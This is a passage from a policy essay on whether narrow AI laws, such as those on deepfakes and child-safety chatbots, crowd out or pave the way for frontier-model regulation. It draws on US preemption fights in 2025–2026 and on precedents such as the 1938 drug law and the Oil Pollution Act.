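People may also stop paying attention because there are too many incidents, whether or not any law follows. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, using a year of search data for each storm or group of storms. Public interest fell significantly during the pandemic and remained lower afterwards. The paper attributes this "narrative numbing" to the flood of information and misinformation around COVID-19 and to political polarisation, which it argues have weakened the effect of disasters and of the stories people tell about them.

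Six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in where they land and what they destroy. Search counts also measure curiosity, which may have little influence on a legislature. Still, if small incidents numb the public, that would be a more serious problem for frontier law than satisfying demand for regulation with a narrow law. A frank explanation can correct the belief that a chatbot law has dealt with AI, but it can't do much for someone who no longer reads stories about AI going wrong. The next Hugging Face breach might then attract less notice than the first, even if it did more damage.

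Public attention to a problem can fall sharply while concern about it barely changes. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces an old one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the first lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent.

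So people may talk about a danger much less and remain just as worried about it. A modest version of the crowding-out argument could still hold for legislation, because a legislator who follows the news may notice that people are talking less about the danger and miss that they are still worried. By 2019, however, British people had been hearing about climate change for decades. Concern about AI catastrophe is newer, so it may be easier to displace.

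### Experiments on distraction

The best-known experiments on distraction in AI test how catastrophic warnings affect worry about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first involved 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, a week after the Swift images spread. The second involved 3,000 people in May, half of them British, and the third involved 4,800 Americans in June.

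Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, participants also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

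Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. The main sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the expected impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

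These experiments test the reverse of the claim that small incidents narrow attention. They show that reading about extinction doesn't make people much less worried about deepfakes, but reading about deepfakes could still make people less worried about extinction. Distraction could easily work in only that direction if concrete stories attract more attention.

No published study seems to have tested how reading about immediate AI harms affects concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi came close, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and also rated existential risks. Their article plots each group's average ratings, but its text doesn't estimate how those headlines affected concern about catastrophe. The data are public, so another researcher could make the comparison fairly easily. The comparison would still cover only opinions after a single set of headlines, while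 legislators face months of news, lobbying and testimony.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the published result only as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. These are more closely tied to lawmaking than survey answers are.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, once believed that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says he has changed his mind, both about the opinions of individuals and about the coalitions that lobby for policy. He sees many cases since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in which AI ethics campaigners and AI safety campaigners benefited from each other, although they were generally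 unwilling to work together. This is an informed observer's judgement, and he gives no count of cases on either side.

One commenter on the essay noticed that nobody had tested the other direction, and suggested how attention might narrow among specialists. People who see a present harm as the real problem with AI would design clever solutions to it, and these might draw money and talented staff away from research on controlling advanced AI. Budgets and hiring records could test this better than opinion polls.

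The essay also argues that hostility to AI ethics had, by association, made the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration and among many members of Congress, which made it harder to get them to listen to concerns about existential risk. Stix and Maas had warned in 2021 that public quarrels could "poison the well" and lead policymakers to see experts as rival interest groups. The danger was real, but the White House's change of attitude after Mythos suggests it was not permanent.

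### Counting state laws

The most striking figures in the crowding-out argument are the numbers of states with each kind of law. These totals are approximate and are for the end of 2025.

| Subject of law | States | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfakes | More than 40 | Includes laws that cover only images of children |
| Election deepfakes | About 28 | Some ban deceptive content, others require labels |
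| Chatbots | 2 to 5 | Two on AI companions, five on a broader definition |
| Frontier models | 2 | California and New York; Illinois followed in July 2026 |

The gap between more than 40 and two may only mean that deepfake laws are easier to pass. They cost the state little, nearly every legislature can find a local victim, and few companies want to defend the conduct the laws prohibit. States also began passing them in 2019, while the first prominent state bill on frontier models, SB 1047, came in 2024. A count also gives equal weight to a one-page label requirement and a law with annual audits.

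The overlap between states with narrow AI laws and states with frontier laws is only weak evidence against crowding out. California, New York and Illinois all had laws on intimate deepfakes before they passed frontier laws, and California and New York were also the first two states with laws on AI companions. If narrow laws exhausted a legislature's interest in AI, these states should have been among the least likely to go further. But active legislatures pass more laws of every kind, which would hide a modest crowding-out effect. Deepfake laws are also too common for their presence in all three states to be strong evidence. Of the 50 states, 43 had one, so three states drawn at random would all have one about 63 per cent of the time.

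A better test would follow similar states over several years to see whether those that had a prominent local incident became more or less likely to consider a frontier bill. Because only three frontier laws have passed so far, the test would also have to count bills introduced and hearings held.

Frontier laws also don't need to spread as widely. An intimate-deepfake law mostly helps people in the state that passes it, so campaigners have reason to seek one in all fifty. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, and nearly all the American ones do business in California, so once SB 53 was in force, an identical law in a second state added little.

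## Child safety in the fight over federal preemption

Since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have tried several times to stop American states from regulating AI. They want federal law to override state law, which is called preemption. The three American frontier laws are all state laws, as are the companion-chatbot laws in California and New York, so a broad federal measure could remove both kinds at once. The fight is the most direct evidence available on whether people who organise around harms to children end up helping or hurting frontier law.

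Groups formed around harms to children may defend states' authority to regulate AI, which would also help protect state laws on frontier AI. But if a federal preemption measure exempts child-safety laws, those groups could stop objecting, and the frontier laws would lose their most popular defenders.

### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule it may contain only budget matters. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal grants. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired because opponents warned states they could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million meant for AI. Legislators from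 all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the ban's loudest critic in her party. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. This was already an attempt at splitting, and it failed because exempt laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. More than 130 organisations objected in a letter that recent child-safety laws burden AI systems by design, since legislators wrote them to address problems that AI and algorithms had created. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the letter seems to have changed Blackburn's mind, and that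 she left the deal when Cruz would not remove the phrase.

She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in sponsoring an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July 2025. Opposition to the provision was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to delete it once he had lost. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

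Parents had joined the fight over the moratorium, including Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, who wrote in a letter that it would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Blackburn said on the Senate floor that the states were the ones protecting children and entertainers.

This is strong evidence of joining. The frontier bills in California and New York, which were not yet law, benefited even though hardly anyone was defending them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects more than 20 statements against the compromise, and none mentions catastrophic risk. Even the Institute for Law & AI, which does much of its work on frontier models, argued that the compromise would fail to protect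 Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law against cloning musicians' voices.

Blackburn's support for the states was also conditional. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*, she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed an online privacy framework and measures like the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), whose Senate version would give online platforms a duty of care towards minors. Her reversal hurt her own cause because it annoyed the leaders of both commerce committees, and IAPP thought KOSA had become much less likely to advance.

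### Whether it would have failed anyway

Many opponents of the moratorium were not mainly concerned about children. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) attributes the defeat to conservatives who distrusted large technology companies, partly because they believed social media firms had stifled speech during the pandemic. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, campaigned against the moratorium on Steve Bannon's show and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Others cared about states' rights. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, called hostility to Big Tech "the differentiating factor". Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene worried about what AI might be able to do in ten years, which is closer to the argument for frontier law than to Garcia's.

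But the timing suggests that Blackburn's departure mattered. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had stayed. He had reason to blame her, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who was on the winning side, also said that just hours before the vote the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican opponents just after Blackburn withdrew. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, three defections would have produced a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie, so deleting the moratorium required a fourth. Davis said at the time that there were already more than three.

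The child-safety objection may well have decided the vote, but only because governors, broadband money and anger at technology companies had already made it close. Blackburn was also defending Nashville's music industry, and her statements do not show which concern mattered more to her. If Cruz had dropped the phrase about burdens, she might have accepted a five-year ban that exempted child-safety laws but still blocked SB 53.

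### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans tried again that autumn. In November they were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead.

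The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It told the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. It also told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties, so such a standard was probably the most direct threat to them.

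The exception for child safety appears only in the section on legislation, which bars officials drafting a proposed federal law from preempting state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. That section makes no exception for frontier laws. The child-safety exception also does not restrict the task force, the list of onerous laws or the funding conditions. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, nevertheless emphasised that the administration would not target child-safety laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

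Several child-protection groups were not satisfied with the text of the executive order. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) warned supporters that a state could still be sued or lose funding over a child-safety law. PACT called the order a gift to Big Tech in *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*.

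NCOSE urged supporters to tell the Justice and Commerce departments that child-safety laws were not overly burdensome. This request was closer to splitting child-safety laws from other AI laws than to joining them, even though NCOSE's opposition looks like joining. Officials could have agreed in writing and still put SB 53 on the list of overly burdensome laws.

The administration then undermined its own exception. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate to oppose a bill that would have required AI developers to publish both public-safety plans and child-protection plans. Because the bill combined the two causes, it was an unusually good test of the exception. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump the next month to object to federal interference. In *Quick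 React* (Winters, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America cited leaked accounts of Sacks phoning lawmakers in Utah and Florida to stop children's AI bills, and concluded that nobody should believe the promised exemptions. The two causes stayed joined after the order largely because these groups did not trust the offer.

### The March framework and Blackburn's trade

The White House (2026) published its recommendations for a federal AI law on 20 March. It said Congress should let states keep "particular laws to protect children", but that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which is almost all a frontier law does. It also asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. For children, it proposed age checks, parental controls and features to reduce the risk of self-harm.

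The exemption was narrower than it sounded. It covered only laws "of general applicability", which apply whatever technology someone uses, such as a ban on child sexual abuse material. California's SB 243 regulates only companion chatbots, so a court might well find that it did not qualify.

Blackburn released her own draft the same week. It combined preemption of state AI laws with KOSA, the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their voice and likeness. States could still set stricter protections for minors. The draft would also have addressed frontier risks by setting up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced systems for severe dangers. Blackburn's position had not really changed, since the draft contained much of what she had said in 2025 that Congress must pass before blocking state laws.

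By June the White House was negotiating with her and other senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years in return for KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, relays the terms from an Axios report. This negotiation is the strongest evidence for splitting among the episodes, because the senator who had done most to defeat the moratorium was now leading the effort to write preemption into law.

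It is weaker evidence about the campaign groups. Some child-safety advocates wanted more than the March framework offered, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee had made a bargain harder by removing the duty of care from its version of KOSA and adding broad preemption. Blackburn told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the standard for safe product design "has to be there". The House passed a bipartisan child-safety package that summer (Miller 2026, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*), but the larger bargain did not become law.

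### The preemption clause of the Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposed almost the reverse exchange. It offered federal rules for frontier models but no child-safety provisions, according to Bullock. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as a developer's work on a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. It exempted generally applicable laws and what it called "post-deployment activities".

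Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Mollenkamp points out in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. It was harder to tell how many other state laws the preemption clause would remove.

No existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no direct precedent. Bullock places the phrase between "relating to", which would cover any state law that merely referred to AI, and "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects courts would look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, the Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did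 not allow states to regulate.

A rule about what a chatbot may say to a child could be overridden for the same reason if a company can obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock therefore thinks the draft might have overridden state chatbot laws such as Idaho's. The draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct.

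Because the clause threatened both kinds of law, opponents combined the arguments. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child-safety and consumer-protection laws "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group focused on frontier AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed preemption, partly because states had done more for child safety.

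A more carefully drafted bill might split this alliance. Bullock predicts that if the preemption clause clearly covered only the three frontier laws, most of the AI safety community and some other opponents, including child-safety advocates, would support the bill or become neutral. Many frontier campaigners could accept such a split because they would be exchanging weak state laws for a stronger federal one.

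### Groups that work on both issues, and their money

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) connects child safety with opposition to federal preemption more clearly than most organisations. In 2025 it criticised the Blackburn–Cruz deal for leaving many laws on AI and children exposed to preemption. Days before Trahan released her draft, ARI began an advertising campaign in her home state of Massachusetts, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" and defended state lawmakers as protectors of families.

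Carson also helped to set up Public First and two super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. He announced them with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Lau and colleagues report that the groups aimed to raise $50 million for candidates who favoured stronger oversight. Leading the Future, on the industry's side, had more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the family of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In December 2025 it launched a $10 million advertising and lobbying campaign for a uniform national policy that would override state laws.

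These amounts were targets and pledges at the end of 2025, not final spending. They show that the frontier campaign had its own money and did not depend entirely on parents' groups, but not that either side changed a vote. Concessions on children also remained possible despite the industry's money, since OpenAI later supported Adam's Law in California.

### When AI bills become partisan

Child safety is useful to both sides because it attracts votes from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines early state laws on AI and identifies four things that can set the parties against each other: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy field the bill falls into. Sponsors can try to place a new issue in a field where they expect less conflict, which the study calls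 "subsystem shopping".

In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsored a bill on algorithms that help decide who is released before trial. The bill nearly failed in committee because of debate over racial bias. It passed unanimously after amendments dropped the requirement to show that the algorithms were unbiased but kept public access to how they worked. In 2021, a Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

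The researchers also surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022. About 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, which were also equally willing to require risk assessments for some products. But 67 per cent of Democrats favoured formal regulation over softer oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. The frontier laws that have passed rely on assessments and disclosure, so they should divide the parties less than a federal licensing regime would. Only about 2 per cent of invited legislators took part in the survey, and the case studies cover only laws enacted before ChatGPT, none of them about child safety. Chinnu Parinandi, interviewed in *Making AI policy* (Grossmann, 2025), found a similar limit to agreement in state bills from 2018 to 2022. Democrats were more supportive of consumer protection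 bills, while other AI bills showed no clear party trend.

In December 2025, a House subcommittee considered 18 bills on children's online safety. Sixteen narrower bills advanced by voice vote. The Kids Online Safety Act advanced by only 13 to 10 and a children's privacy bill by 14 to 10, because many Democrats objected that the two bills' preemption clauses would override stronger state laws. Preemption had made even child safety partisan, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to pass preemption by attaching it to child safety.

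Republicans also disagree about which state laws to preempt. The America First Policy Institute is a think tank close to Trump. Its *An America First Federal AI Framework* supports keeping both child safety and transparency protections, but opposes what it calls ideological mandates, like Colorado's. If that distinction prevailed, SB 53 would have a good chance of surviving alongside the chatbot laws.

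### The position in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override them by other means, through the executive order, the March framework and a policy statement proposed by the FTC. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law. But pressure can lead a state to weaken its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination with a weaker one in May, before any court had decided the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it. The executive order did not exempt Colorado's law or the frontier laws.

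In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act makes the most exact split between child safety and frontier AI rules. As introduced in July, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main contents of the frontier laws. The bill expressly preserves state protections for minors.

On 19 November, however, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The fact that children's groups had joined does not explain this change very well, because the July bill had already given them their exemption. It mainly benefits frontier laws. Frontier campaigners had opposed preemption since June, and Democrats had just won control of both chambers of Congress from January in the midterm elections (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI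 Policy*). These seem likelier reasons, though Trahan may have had others.

A floor would still remove some state rules, and someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. The 72-hour limit from July would replace California's 15-day deadline for incident reports if the revised bill keeps it. Illinois's audits would be harder to judge, because a court or an agency would have to compare two auditing systems before either had much of a track record.

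## The argument that small incidents prepare the way for broader law

Many supporters of frontier law argue that a shocking incident can help pass a law that covers much more than the incident's own cause, provided that somebody has a broad proposal ready at the time. They also expect institutions that deal with one harm, such as a complaints office or a profession of auditors, to take on others later. The precedent that best fits this argument is the poisoning of more than a hundred Americans by a medicine in the autumn of 1937.

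### The elixir and the drug law of 1938

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, a valuable new treatment for streptococcal infections, as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's appearance, flavour and fragrance. The law did not require a test for toxicity, and nobody did one before the company shipped 240 gallons as Elixir Sulfanilamide.

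Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) puts the deaths at more than 100 in 15 states. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. A 1995 medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, counts 105. The company's owner said he did not feel "there was any responsibility on our part".

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine because its label was misleading. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no power to act. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and with help from doctors and local officials they recovered all but about six gallons. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* credits the operation with saving as many as 4,000 lives.

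A much broader bill, covering food, drugs and cosmetics, had been before Congress for over four years. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced it in June 1933 to replace a 1906 law that allowed companies to sell a lethal drug as long as they labelled it correctly. Its opponents included makers of patent medicines, publishers who feared losing advertising, and apple growers who disliked limits on insecticide residues. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it by the time people began to die.

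The pending bill probably would not have prevented the poisonings, so this is a weaker example of a ready proposal waiting for a window than it first appears. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, thought the disaster could easily have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions. Those versions would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug without arguing about its name, but none required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Cavers, a law professor, had helped draft the 1933 bill and admitted that this made him a biased judge of it. The drafters had kept the FDA's existing role of catching offenders after the event, and he believed Congress would never have accepted anything as ambitious as a general licensing system.

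The duty to show safety came from bills that members of Congress introduced after the deaths. Copeland's bill barred companies from shipping any drug "not generally recognized as safe" across state lines unless the government had found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a more complete version, which a House committee added to the main bill. President Roosevelt signed the resulting bill on 25 June 1938.

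The new clause covered every new drug, regardless of its ingredients or the condition it treated. A manufacturer had to send the government its safety studies, the drug's full composition, its manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. It could begin selling after 60 days unless the government refused or extended the review, which could last up to 180 days. The clause took effect immediately, a year before most of the law. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, calls this pre-market approval, although at the time a company did not need the government's explicit approval to begin selling.

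So one company's medicine led to a duty on every maker of new drugs, which strongly supports the idea that an incident can help a broader proposal become law. The case is weaker support for preparing the proposal in advance, because the most important clause was not in the pending bill. The bill mainly gave Congress something to attach the clause to.

### What the poisonings did not settle

Scholars often explain regulation by what *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with rules. The FDA's official history explains the 1938 law this way, but Cavers remembered very little public interest in the bill. In the *New York Times* index he found one front-page story about it in five years, about a disturbance in the Senate gallery in 1935. Five months after the law passed, consumer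 groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

The two accounts are compatible. Newspapers and radio stations carried warnings about the elixir, and a mother whose child had died wrote to Roosevelt begging him to prevent such sales. Many Americans could have known about the poisonings without ever hearing of Copeland's bill. If so, legislators did not need the public to understand the wider legislation, which is encouraging for campaigners with a complicated proposal.

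The deaths did much less to advance the parts of the bill that organised interests opposed. Its supporters wanted the FDA to police drug advertising. In early 1938, months after the poisonings, Congress instead gave the job to the Federal Trade Commission, which had few powers to punish an advertiser beyond ordering it to stop. The apple growers then won a House provision that would have let any one of more than eighty federal district courts block a food or drug regulation nationwide. The agriculture secretary said he would rather keep the 1906 law than accept the provision. The House passed the bill with it anyway, and negotiators from the two chambers later softened the provision.

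By contrast, the Senate passed Copeland's separate bill on new drugs without debate. The poisonings made it very hard to oppose a safety check on new drugs, but not to oppose limits on insecticide. If someone attached a frontier-model clause to a popular chatbot bill, the chatbot provisions might likewise pass easily while the clause faced its usual opponents.

### Thalidomide and the institution that Congress had built

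The 1938 law also gives the best example of an institution that proved useful against a harm other than the one that prompted it. Congress created the law's procedure for new drugs because a solvent had destroyed people's kidneys. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used the procedure to keep asking for more evidence. The company still had no permission when reports of the birth defects arrived, and the drug stayed off the American market.

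Thalidomide was largely a near miss for the United States. Ballentine observes that it also helped to pass another pending bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962. That law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, although thalidomide's danger had nothing to do with whether it worked. The bill's sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, had started by investigating high drug prices, but Congress dropped his main proposals on prices. This is probably the clearest case of a prepared proposal passing because of an incident it did not really fit.

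The example also has limits, because the harms differed but the industry, the agency and the point of control stayed the same throughout. The FDA could ask a company for evidence about a new drug before anyone sold it.

### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

The Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in March 1989. According to Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), the spill broke a deadlock in Congress that had lasted fourteen years. One of the main obstacles had been that the House and the Senate could not agree whether a federal law on oil spill liability should preempt stricter state laws. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 left the state laws in place.

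The act covered oil terminals, pipelines and offshore platforms as well as ships like the tanker in Alaska. It phased out single-hulled tankers, made companies plan for large spills and increased their liability. It also let the government spend up to $1 billion per incident from a trust fund that Congress had set up in 1986 but had never authorised anyone to use. In this case, much of the solution already existed when the spill created an opportunity to legislate.

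More than one spill may have helped the bill pass. In June 1989, three more vessels spilled oil in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas within about a day. The following February, another tanker fouled beaches around Huntington Beach, California, while Congress was still working on the bill. Legislators from states far from Alaska now had to worry about spills at home, which fits the finding that policy windows tend to open as experience accumulates.

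The act's treatment of offshore platforms shows that a law can cover a hazard without doing much about it. The drafters included platforms but were mostly thinking about tankers. The act normally capped a platform operator's liability for damages at $75 million, in addition to cleanup costs. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico did billions of dollars' worth of damage. An AI law written after a chatbot death could similarly mention loss of control but do little to address it.

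### Why some disasters change law and others do not

*After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland wanted to know what makes some disasters draw more attention than others. His lecture slides, which MIT OpenCourseWare publishes, list five things that he expected to matter:

- the amount of media coverage
- the deaths and damage
- the scope of the disaster
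- how many people and groups mobilise to discuss it
- the tone of that discussion towards existing policy

The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, and tone mattered more for earthquakes. Birkland attributed this to earthquakes involving more politics. In congressional testimony, for example, witnesses who discussed earthquakes without naming a particular one talked most about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme begun in 1977 that supports research and safer building. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they named a storm. Engineers and seismologists had a preventive policy to defend and improve, while people who worked on hurricanes had no equivalent.

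Testimony about specific earthquakes fits poorly with the argument that incidents lead to broader law. When witnesses named a specific earthquake, their main topic was relief, as it was for hurricanes. Even in a field with an organised group of specialists and a preventive programme, a particular disaster turned discussion towards repairing the damage.

Photographs could show the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill, while the effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident were intangible, and people were already bitterly divided over nuclear power. Birkland found that the nuclear accident had less concrete results in Congress. But it led American nuclear companies to found an institute in December 1979 to inspect one another's plants, and after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 operators around the world used it as a model for an international association. The institute outlasted its original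 purpose but stayed within the nuclear industry.

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists conditions for policy change that include media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, existing advocacy groups and existing policy ideas. Campaigns on children's chatbots meet all four. Frontier AI legislation also has advocacy groups and policy ideas, including the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors had a draft before the Hugging Face breach became public. But its supporters have had more difficulty convincing people that the issue matters to them, and having a draft ready does not make that easier.

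### School shootings and the question of learning

School shootings show that a terrible event, a ready proposal and wide public sympathy may not be enough to produce a law. These shootings get a great deal of attention from legislators, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change policy. When an issue is this contested, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out other accounts.

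In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed wider background checks on gun buyers. Their amendment won 54 votes but needed 60, so it failed even though the victims were sympathetic and the text was already drafted. Such events do sometimes lead to legislation, as when Congress passed a modest gun law about a month after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

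American politicians do not yet divide over AI as they do over guns. Supporters of frontier law therefore have a reason to act early, because a policy window will help them less if the parties have already taken fixed positions when it opens.

DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, warn that new legislation after an event is not evidence of learning. They distinguish instrumental learning, which concerns whether a particular policy tool works, from social learning, which concerns the causes of a problem and how people define it.

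The researchers' example is COVID-19. Congress enacted 11 laws in response to the pandemic between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws dealt with the pandemic's immediate effects, and none changed institutions to prevent another one. The researchers saw instrumental learning in one case, when Congress altered a loan programme after small businesses complained about its rules. They wrote during the pandemic, so their judgement was early.

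The same caution applies to counting AI laws. A legislature that requires chatbots to refer users to a crisis line has responded to a death, but it may not have learned why the chatbot behaved as it did. It would be better evidence of learning if the legislature later changed the law because the referrals had failed, or decided to investigate how companies train these systems.

### Preparing a proposal before the crisis

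Campaigners who accept this history usually conclude that they should prepare. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay for researchers and advocates worried about AI risk, gives this advice in the most detail and treats it as a hypothesis to test. It recommends writing proposals that are short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to survive scrutiny, and circulating them before anyone needs them. It also recommends spending years getting to know legislative staff, since members of Congress tend to listen to people they already trust before they listen to outside experts. Its final recommendation is to explain the problem in advance, so that company talking points do not become the standard account of a crisis.

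Much of this preparation took place during the campaign for the 1938 law. The FDA could not spend public money on lobbying Congress, but it could put together an exhibition of dangerous cosmetics, useless medicines and misleading labels. The exhibition, which a columnist called the Chamber of Horrors, showed people the problem years before the elixir. Copeland consulted the agency constantly, and its head of enforcement, C. W. Crawford, kept in touch with the committees.

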